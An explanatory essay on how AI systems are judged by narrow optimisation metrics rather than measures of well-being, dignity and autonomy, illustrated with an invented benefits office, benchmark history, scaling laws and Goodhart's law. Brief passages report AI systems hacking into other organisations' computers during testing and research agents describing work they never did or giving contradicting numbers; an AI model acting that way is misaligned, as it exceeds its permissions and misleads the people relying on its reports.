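# Optimisation Metrics and Measures of Well-Being, Dignity, Autonomy and Resilience in Evaluating AI Systems

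## What are optimisation metrics and well-being measures?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) judge their systems mostly by numbers that are easy to collect, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly, its response time, its user ratings and the time people spend using it. An optimisation metric is a number like these that developers try to raise or lower when they build, tune or choose between AI systems. A well-being measure is an indicator, scale or test of how well people's lives go, or of a related value such as dignity or autonomy. Some philosophers, social scientists and engineers want to judge AI by well-being measures as well, because a system can be fast, accurate and popular and still leave the people who deal with it worse off. Opponents reply that anyone can check a count of correct answers, but there is no agreed way to measure dignity, and that measuring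 something important badly may do more harm than measuring something less important well.

### A benefits office and its numbers

Suppose a public benefits office, invented here but similar to real ones, uses an AI system to decide claims for sickness and housing benefit and to answer claimants' questions by chat. Its managers will naturally track optimisation metrics such as the number of claims settled per hour, the cost of each decision, the share of decisions that are correct, and the star ratings claimants give the chat.

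An objective is narrower. It is the quantity that a training process adjusts the model to increase or decrease. If the office's supplier trained the system on ten years of old claims, the objective was probably the gap between the model's predictions and caseworkers' decisions at the time, which training reduced. Staff at the office need never look at this gap. They look at accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. In practice, a decision counts as correct if it matches a caseworker's. This agreement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. It is an imperfect one because caseworkers make mistakes, sometimes the same mistake for years. Accuracy also does not distinguish overpayments from wrongful refusals. At 95 per cent accuracy, 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, whether the office overpaid 500 people or turned away 500 who had a right to the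 money.

To choose between suppliers, the office would want a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. The tasks might be 2,000 old claims with agreed answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored answer. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3 per cent used exact matching, alone or with other metrics. It costs almost nothing and suits questions with one short correct answer, but much of what a claimant types into a chat window has no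 stored answer to match. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

How a proxy is calculated can matter a good deal. The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, publishes an "average speed of answer" for its national phone line. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) examined this figure. The average was 15.9 minutes, the radio station KFGO reported, but the agency had recorded a wait of zero for every caller who immediately asked for a callback. Those callers actually waited one hour and 51 minutes, while people who stayed on the line waited 59 minutes. If these two groups make up the whole average, about 27 per cent of callers held (15.9 divided by 59), and counting the callback wait in full would raise the average to roughly 97 minutes. According to Fox News,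 the agency's wait-time metrics also excluded about 25 million calls that ended without service.

The Social Security Administration took the audit as a vindication. Its news release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, stressed that the auditors had found the published metrics accurate. This is partly fair, since the agency had correctly calculated the number it defined, and people waiting for a callback can do other things in a way that people on hold cannot. The problem was that the agency and its head, Frank Bisignano, used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably, as Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) pointed out.

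A similar exchange in Britain was mostly about money and error rates. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI had referred for investigation, what share of those referrals were upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristics such as race, sex and disability. In the reply, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department denied using AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It then cited a commitment to £14.6 billion of gross savings by the end of 2030–31 and a fall in benefit fraud from a peak of 3.0 per cent to 2.2 per cent. The exchange included no figure on claimants' stress, and nobody had asked for one. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) described a trial in which an AI model selects claims for review and staff make all the decisions,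 amid concerns about bias, transparency and claimants' stress.

Claimants want quick and correct decisions too, so the office's metrics matter to them. But a claimant may also care whether the office gave her a reason she could understand, whether she could reach a person, whether the office wrote to her as if she were a suspect, and whether she could get a wrong decision reversed before her rent was due. The office can process more claims per hour while doing worse on all of these.

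### Training on preferences, and models as judges

Developers usually shape a chat system by preference-based training: they train the model to produce the answers that human raters, or a model of them, prefer. In outline, the language model writes two replies to the same message and a rater picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r* so that the gap between two scores predicts the rater's pick. A common formula puts the probability that the rater prefers reply A to reply B at 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a gap of 2 means A wins about 88 times in 100. Finally the developers train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. (Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.)

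The reward score is now the objective. It is a proxy for raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for good answers. A rater working for the benefits office might spend a minute or two judging a reply to a refused claimant, and would never learn whether the claimant appealed or whether the appeal succeeded.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use a large language model (LLM) as a judge to score other models' answers against a written rubric. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1 per cent used an LLM judge at least in part, and 13.0 per cent used human ratings. The office could use an LLM judge to score every chat from the past year for respect, for example, but someone would still have to define respect in the rubric.

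### Four theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. The capability approach, which developed between economics and political philosophy, is a fourth. Suppose the office is testing two chatbots on people whose claims it has just refused. The soothing chatbot is brief and kind, expresses regret about the decision and wishes them well. The explaining chatbot explains the rule they failed to meet, names the missing document and describes how to appeal, and many people come away rattled.

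Hedonists define well-being as the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the view its best-known modern form, weighed an experience by its intensity and duration, so an office that took this view would ask claimants how they felt at intervals in the weeks after the chat and add up the answers. The soothing chatbot would probably score higher in a survey straight after the chat, but it may score lower over three months if the explaining chatbot leads to successful appeals and the money relieves a lot of misery.

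The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you value most for the rest of your life while you believed they were real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. A claimant who leaves the soothing chat falsely believing that somebody is looking into her case is in a similar position on a much smaller scale. Hedonists reply that our distrust of the machine may itself be a habit that brings us more pleasure in the long run, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism too quickly.

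Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. They are dominant today because of welfare economics. Pleasure is private and hard to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which people reveal through their choices and which can be valued in money. Star ratings and preference-based training are convenient in the same way. On the simplest version of the theory, the office should check whether claimants got what they asked for.

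That version has trouble with people who don't want something only because they know too little about it. In one example, a young man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood can stay or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either job, so he stays. Similarly, a claimant who has never heard of a disability supplement does not want one, and may well give five stars to a chat that never mentioned it. Theorists have responded by asking what a person would want if fully informed. This favours the chatbot that explains, but the theory loses most of its practical appeal, because nobody can tell from a click what a user would want if fully informed.

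Objective-list theories name goods, such as knowledge or friendship, whose value to a person is not just a matter of enjoying or wanting them. Theories of flourishing, which define well-being as living and functioning well across several areas of life, are usually of this type. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list, for example, has positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A benefits office that used such a list would look beyond the chat and check six months later whether the people it refused still had a home and friends and understood their situation. Critics call these theories elitist and question what authority the office has to decide what is good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Hybrid theories partly answer this objection by counting a listed good only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

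The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began the capability approach, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has developed it in the most detail. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) states its question as "What is each person able to do and to be?" Functionings are the things a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, and capabilities are the real opportunities to achieve them. Sen illustrates the difference with a person who fasts and a person who starves, who both go without food although only the person fasting could eat.

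A person can have a right on paper without the capability to exercise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who is free to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no car. Claimants can face the same problem with appeals. If the form exists only online and a claimant has no computer, she cannot appeal even after the chatbot has explained how. The office would therefore test whether claimants in different circumstances can complete an appeal, and let them decide whether to make one.

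Sen's reasons for rejecting simpler measures also apply to the office. Equal payments do not give people equal freedom when one of them must first buy a wheelchair. Satisfaction is an unreliable measure because people who have been deprived for a long time tend to cope by lowering their expectations, so the most neglected claimants may be the easiest to satisfy.

Sen leaves open which capabilities count, while Nussbaum lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a decent political order must bring every citizen above a threshold in each, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. Nussbaum's *Human Rights and Human Capabilities* (2007) describes the capabilities approach as a type of human rights approach.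 Like other human rights approaches, it is concerned with each person, so a high average does not make up for anyone falling below a threshold.

### Dignity, autonomy and resilience

Dignity has two senses that matter for AI. Intrinsic dignity is the equal worth every person has. Status dignity is the standing and respect that other people and institutions can grant or withhold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* lists further meanings, such as composure under insult, and philosophers dispute whether the word refers to a single concept.

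Nussbaum uses an example from education law to distinguish dignity from satisfaction. Many people with severe cognitive disabilities might be satisfied without schooling, but she argues that a state violates the dignity of a child with Down syndrome if it fails to develop the child's mind. Respect is also the one thing she would not make optional. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, which they can keep or pay back in exchange for respectful treatment, and she calls this unacceptable. By the same reasoning, the benefits office should not offer a faster but ruder queue, even if many claimants would choose it. A measure based on claimants' choices would count that queue as a success.

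Autonomy is a person's capacity to form their own values and decisions and to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) adds that the person's motives must not come from manipulation or other distorting forces, though theorists disagree about which forces count as distorting. A chatbot that steers people into withdrawing claims they would have won violates their autonomy, even if they click "withdraw" themselves.

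Resilience is the capacity of a person, organisation or society to keep working through a disturbance and to recover from it. In the office, that means, for example, being able to send payments when the system is down for a week and having staff who remember how to decide a claim by hand.

### From a value to a number

Dignity and autonomy, like "reasoning", are constructs, abstract qualities that nobody can observe directly and that have to be inferred from indicators. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is therefore a problem familiar to social scientists, who have spent decades measuring constructs such as ideology, democracy and media bias. They adapt a scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier and work through one example, measuring text that demeans social groups.

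They begin with the background concept, which covers every social group and every possible meaning of "demeaning". They then narrow it to an explicit definition, a process they call systematisation. They choose some groups, for instance women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and borrow a definition from earlier research, under which demeaning text has dehumanising or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too loose for counting, so they draw on disciplines such as sociolinguistics and social psychology for patterns a reader can identify in the text: equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, or recommending that its members be treated like animals. The indicator for each pattern is the number of times it occurs. If *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on up to *n*ₖ are the counts for *k* patterns in one output,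 the score for that output is *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ, and the score for a batch is the sum of its outputs' scores. Even simple addition involves a judgement, because it treats one comparison to a disease as exactly as bad as one comparison to an object.

The next step is operationalisation, the choice of observations and scoring rules that will stand for the construct. A person or program then has to do the counting. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, and members of the groups know things about such remarks that outsiders miss. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, are probably the cheapest and may need the most training. Whoever does the counting needs written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a few trial runs to find ambiguities in them.

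Then the evaluators apply the instrument to a sample of the system's outputs, and the choice of sample determines what the result describes. A thousand chats with people the benefits office had just refused would quite likely give a worse result than a thousand drawn from everyone who contacted it. In the last step, which Wallach and colleagues call interrogation, the evaluators check the definition, the instrument and the results.

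Keeping the definition separate from the instrument is useful politically as well as scientifically, because claimants can argue about whether five listed patterns cover what they mean by contempt, but can hardly argue with a classifier. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often jump straight from the broad concept to the instrument. They give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both relied on crowdworkers and gave them only a high-level definition, so each worker had to decide alone whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. In a wider review, Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 per cent of articles defined what their benchmark measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested.

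A careful definition takes weeks of reading and argument, which is part of why people define concepts by whatever is easy to count. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, had a language model write definitions of "hate-based rhetoric" and "digital empathy". One expert per concept spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 to 5. An account of digital empathy produced by a single prompt earned a 4 for clarity, while every other specification got a 1 or a 2, including those the researchers had rebuilt by hand from published human work. These scores are weak evidence, since there were only two experts and both were co-authors. Still, an office that used a language model to define respectful treatment should expect to get a first draft quickly and then edit it heavily.

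### Kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct its makers say it does. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues offered any evidence of it. Such evidence is hard to get because nobody has a list of true dignity scores to check new ones against. Evaluators therefore have to assess validity in several ways, and Wallach and colleagues describe seven, some of which overlap. Suppose the benefits office measures disrespect by counting the accusing or belittling sentences in each chat.

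A measure has content validity if it covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else. In the example of demeaning text, people with disabilities might object that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational". The office can test its count of accusing sentences by asking refused claimants what humiliated them and checking whether the count would have caught it. The count would miss, for example, having to describe the same illness five times.

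A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with validated measures of the same or a similar thing. The office can check whether the count rises and falls with claimants' answers to an established questionnaire about respectful treatment. It should also check for discriminant validity, which means that the measure doesn't simply track something else. If the count merely follows whether the office refused the claim, it measures refusals rather than how respectfully the office treated claimants.

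A measure has predictive validity if it predicts a separate outcome that should be related to the concept. For example, the office could check whether claimants whose chats had a high count abandon their claims more often over the next month. If they don't, the count may be wrong, or the office may have misunderstood how disrespect affects people, and it can't tell which from this result alone.

Checks like these hold only in their original setting. A count that works on English chats may fail on Welsh letters, and Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to retest validity whenever they put an instrument to a new use.

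Consequential validity, which the psychologist Samuel Messick brought into testing in the 1980s, concerns what measuring does to people. A developer who uses the score for demeaning text to filter a chatbot may block replies to members of the groups the score is meant to protect when they ask for help writing about their own lives. The office would have to watch what happens once managers reward a low count of accusing sentences. The count would improve if the chatbot became more respectful, but also if it stopped telling claimants that their figures do not add up, which they badly need to know before an investigator calls. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems optimise for it.

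## Why do efficiency, scale and prediction dominate AI development?

The reasons are partly technical and partly institutional. Training a model takes millions of small corrections, and only a measure that is easy to compute can guide that many. Researchers also rank one another's work on shared benchmarks, investors can forecast how more computing power will affect prediction error, and companies earn money from usage that their servers already record.

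### Training needs a fast, cheap signal

A language model in training reads a passage and gives a probability to every word that could come next. If the word that actually follows had probability *p*, the training program computes a penalty of −ln *p*, called the loss. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have lowered the loss. A thousand-word letter supplies about a thousand of these penalties, and nobody has to label anything because the text already shows which word comes next. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), researchers at Google discovered in 2013 that models learn well from such tasks, which opened up far larger datasets than people could afford to label.

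Now suppose the benefits office wanted to train its chatbot to help refused claimants keep their homes. Say 5 per cent of them lose their home within six months, and a better chatbot would cut that to 4 per cent. The office would have to follow about 6,700 claimants on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. After six months it would have about 13,400 yes-or-no answers, roughly the number of penalties the language model gets from 13 letters, and they would support only one comparison. The office still wouldn't know which sentences in the chats had helped (the credit-assignment problem).

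Reinforcement learning faces the same difficulty. In this method, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

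This explains the training objective better than it explains the other things developers measure. The office can't train a chatbot on evictions, but it could use them to choose between two finished chatbots, and six months is not long in public procurement. Developers have also found ways to get a fast signal for a vague quality. A reward model scores how good an answer is, and someone could build one to score respect, though its scores might not be valid.

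### Benchmarks with a public ranking

For its first three decades, AI research had no common way to measure progress. Its main American funder was DARPA, the US military's research agency, which gave large grants to a few elite groups and asked for little in return. According to a DARPA-commissioned history quoted by Koch and Peterson, programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged presentations by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

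Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to funders to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". So when Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, wanted to fund it on a small budget in 1985, he proposed a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the team with the most correct words would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Deborah Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives more of the credit to Fred Jelinek of IBM, who had been developing a common framework since the mid-1980s, and to Charles Wayne of DARPA.

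Koch and Peterson write that Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses probabilities estimated from recordings to pick the most likely sequence of words. Linguists had dismissed this approach as "dumb engineering", but BBN won narrowly. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical model won easily. Everybody knew that counting correct words was a crude measure, since mishearing "the" counts as much as mishearing "not", but it settled an argument that years of debate had left open.

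The common task framework, named by the linguist Mark Liberman, has three parts: a public set of training data, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee who scores each entry on test data that the competitors cannot see. The statistician Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), calls it the "crucial but unappreciated" method behind the success of predictive modelling. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds a fourth part, the public leaderboard. A leaderboard helps funders because it shows outsiders who is ahead without requiring them to understand any of the methods.

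The practice spread from speech to translation, information retrieval and computer vision. Eventually a top score was almost required for publication at the main machine-learning conferences. Koch and Peterson argue that this made researchers cautious, because the safest way to get a top score is to slightly improve the current best system. They call the outcome an epistemic monoculture, meaning a field that pursues one approach and judges it by one value, predictive accuracy. Early papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots. In Koch and Peterson's count of publications from 1993 to 2018, work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) rises sharply from 2013, while work on the alternatives stays flat. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats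 Koch's list of the resulting harms, which includes privacy and copyright violations, distress among underpaid data workers, and high energy use.

The history only partly supports this argument. Benchmarks dominated machine learning from the late 1980s, yet Koch and Peterson describe some twenty years in which decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian networks and neural networks all flourished under them. The field narrowed only when neural networks began to improve with every increase in data and computing power. Benchmarks displaced other scientific virtues, such as simplicity and explainability, but not measures of well-being, which AI research did not have. They did affect these wider values by leaving the choice of task to whoever funded the contest, such as DARPA, which wanted transcripts and translations.

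### Scaling laws

Neural networks pulled ahead of other methods in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. AlexNet's design closely followed a network from 1989, which had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and its makers trained it on graphics chips designed for video games.

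Eight years later Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put a formula to the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many language models of different sizes and found that, if developers divide their computing power *C* well between model size and data, the loss *L* follows

*L*(*C*) ≈ (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

where *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an improvement of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much. Those are steep terms, but they held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could train a few small models, draw the line and read off what a large one would achieve.

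In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the effects of the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* (a token is a word or part of one):

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The first term is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were, because text is never fully predictable. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. DeepMind used roughly the same computing power to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a lower loss of 1.94, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests. Developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little data. Both papers are now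 out of date, because developers also spend heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason at length before they answer, which neither formula covers.

Scale attracted investment because a new idea might fail, whereas more data and computing power would almost certainly lower a model's loss. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the gains might shrink "but at least you are guaranteed". Scale also moved decisions about AI development to the companies that could pay for it. In 2022 the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

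The formulas forecast a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. A model with a lower loss on the benefits office's old letters is better at predicting what caseworkers wrote, including the curt and suspicious parts. No comparable formula exists for claimants' well-being, and a finance director will usually fund the improvement that can be forecast.

### Usage and revenue

A chat service has to receive each message to answer it, so its servers hold a record of who wrote, when, and for how long. From this record a company can quickly compute retention, the share of users who are still there after a month or a year, without surveying them. Higher retention brings in more money. If 5 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays 1 / 0.05 = 20 months and, at $20 a month, pays $400. Cutting cancellations to 4 per cent raises that to 25 months and $500.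 The servers keep no such record of whether a subscriber is sleeping better or has made up with her sister.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) lists adoption, productivity, engagement, efficiency and financial return among the narrow proxies that most AI systems now optimise. It adds that companies have a financial reason to maximise engagement, particularly as advertising comes to AI assistants. The paper synthesises other people's work and proposes a rival metric, so it is better evidence that this incentive exists than of how strongly firms act on it. The incentive also varies with the business model. Advertisers pay for attention, so a company that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer with its assistant. Under a flat subscription, extra use raises the company's computing costs without raising its revenue, so its ideal customer may be someone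 who renews each month and seldom uses the assistant.

The profit motive explains much less about the benefits office, which sells nothing and whose claimants can't go elsewhere. It still counts claims per hour because it must account for its budget. Ruan and colleagues cite research linking well-being to higher productivity and income growth over time, which suggests that firms and agencies may have some financial reason to care about well-being. But those returns come slowly and go partly to other people, whereas the log is available immediately.

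### What machine-learning papers appeal to

If these pressures shape research, they should be visible in how researchers justify their work. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, over 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every value expressed in each sentence, meaning any property presented as desirable in machine-learning research.

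The team began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, so that they would notice any that appeared. They then worked through ten papers together, adding new values as they came up, until everyone agreed, and applied the growing list to the rest. Two people independently coded 40 per cent of the papers. They agreed on 87 per cent of the sentence-level decisions, but their agreement about which values a whole paper contained was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.45 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Kappa was 0.60 for whether a paper justified itself by a social need and 0.79 for whether it discussed possible harm.

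| What the paper contains | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Appeal to performance | 96% |
| Appeal to generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Appeal to efficiency | 84% |
| Any mention of a social need | 32% |
| At least some argument linking the work to that need | 15% |
| Any mention of possible harm | 2% |
| Appeal to autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

The close reading shows that researchers who praised efficiency usually meant that a method allowed bigger models or datasets. Only 15 per cent of the papers that valued efficiency valued methods that needed few resources. Researchers computed performance as average correctness, weighting every case equally, and did not discuss this choice. Equal weighting can hide poor results for small groups. Over the same decade, the share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24 to 55 per cent.

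A short conference paper on a faster optimisation algorithm has no obvious reason to discuss autonomy, even if its writers care about it a great deal, so the counts may not show what researchers themselves value. Birhane and colleagues also deliberately chose influential papers, so their counts don't describe the whole field. The sample predates chatbots with mass audiences and ends just before NeurIPS began asking for statements of broader impact in 2020, so the 2 per cent figure is surely too low for papers written since. But researchers write to win over reviewers, and the counts are good evidence of what they thought reviewers would reward. The study's larger claim, that these values help to concentrate power, rests on interpretation of the texts and is more open to dispute.

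*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) identifies the ten most common values from a reading of 100 abstracts and aims to detect them automatically. The list includes performance, novelty and efficiency, but also societal implications and a category that combines fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. Social values are therefore common enough in computer science as a whole to make the top ten, though neither dignity nor autonomy has its own category. With its different method, the study extends the work of Birhane and colleagues more than it replicates it. They had also tried automatic labelling, and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed subtler ones.

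### The case for narrow metrics

Defenders of benchmarks can point to the 1987 speech contest, where a crude count of correct words let an unfashionable method beat a far more prestigious one. The same thing happened to neural networks, according to the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). Many researchers looked down on deep learning and began to accept it only after it did strikingly well on ImageNet, a test they all knew. Wilson thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without ImageNet. A panel of experts weighing theoretical depth, elegance and promise might well have kept backing the established methods.

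Shared metrics also let strangers build on each other's work. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), Donoho argues that computational research speeds up when people share data and code and work on the same challenge problems, all with almost no effort. Each of these practices matters, as the million-dollar Netflix prize for predicting film ratings illustrates. Teams had the same data and challenge, but they could not readily build on one another's programs because code was not widely shared.

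In theory, researchers who test on the same data for years will end up fitting their methods to its quirks. Statisticians used to recommend locking test sets away for this reason, but machine-learning researchers published theirs online. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because by the textbook they should have failed. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the published scores had overstated performance, but the models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones. Comparisons across different tests are less reliable. The position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites studies in which the winner depended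 more on the choice of test set than on the method, and in which random variation between training runs could outweigh the reported gain. A finding that one model beats another may be reliable for one kind of photograph but not for vision in general.

The best recent evidence for the defence comes from mathematics. In August 2026 an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that anyone competent could check, and Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, describe AI as solving extremely complex open problems "at a remarkable clip". Even a proof that took years to find can be checked mechanically if it is written in a suitable formal language. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that pass, and others can verify the result without trusting the company. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, discusses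 these results alongside disclosures from the same summer that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked into other organisations' computers during testing. Taylor, who runs an AI company, concludes that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind what they can do.

The argument for measures that can be checked also applies to public offices. Auditors could expose the problem with the Social Security Administration's waiting-time figures because waits are measured in minutes and could be recalculated with callbacks included. If the agency had published a score for respectful service, it could have defended almost any value. People with little power may benefit most from figures that their lawyers can recalculate.

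### Tasks without an answer key

The same success may be making AI's abilities uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are writing about whether AI can automate AI research, and most tests of that use tasks with an automatic score.

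Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The team gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They tested sensible hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half the money for model use unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results. Two papers are a tiny sample and, as Kirgis and colleagues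 acknowledge, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have favoured their own approach.

Other tests from the autumn of 2026 also found agents weak at research. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each, on questions from scientists at US national laboratories who listed in advance what a good answer must contain. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. When the evaluation group METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one, and the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's gains. The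 chasm does not explain this last result well, because the gains had a clear numerical score and the agents still lacked a new idea.

Hall and Myers, however, found that the newest models do well at study design, a task with no clear answer key. The models designed better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, although they mostly failed to pick better questions. Showing that the gap is growing would also require repeated scores on both verifiable tasks and tasks that are harder to verify. Verifiable tasks have years of scores, while Kirgis and colleagues provide a first measurement for the others, on models that already have successors. A gap in 2026 is well supported, at least for research, but its growth is still a conjecture.

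None of these experiments involved anything like a conversation with a frightened claimant, which may be difficult to evaluate for different reasons, but the economics of measuring would be similar. To grade two papers, Kirgis and colleagues needed days of work from experts who had spent months on the same question. A benchmark with stored answers can grade thousands of replies overnight and can be rerun on next month's new model for almost nothing.

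## What happens when a narrow metric is optimised?

Optimising a narrow metric usually improves things at first. A benefits office that starts counting claims per hour will probably find and remove delays that helped nobody. Once the easy gains run out, the office can raise the number only by sacrificing something the metric leaves out, or by finding a way to raise it that has nothing to do with service. AI systems can reach that point quickly because training adjusts a model millions of times to improve its score.

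### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Goodhart's law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in his 1975 writing on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. The law does not explain why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the collapse, which often occur together.

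Regressional Goodhart arises because a metric *M* equals the true goal *G* plus noise, so whoever picks the highest *M* picks partly for a high *G* and partly for lucky noise. Suppose the office compares forty chatbots by claimants' ratings, and that true quality and noise vary equally, each following a bell curve around zero. If the top chatbot scores 3, it is still the best choice, but its expected true quality is only 1.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and treats this form of Goodhart as the easiest to deal with, because a statistician can discount the score in advance. Nobody can remove the effect entirely, since no metric is exact.

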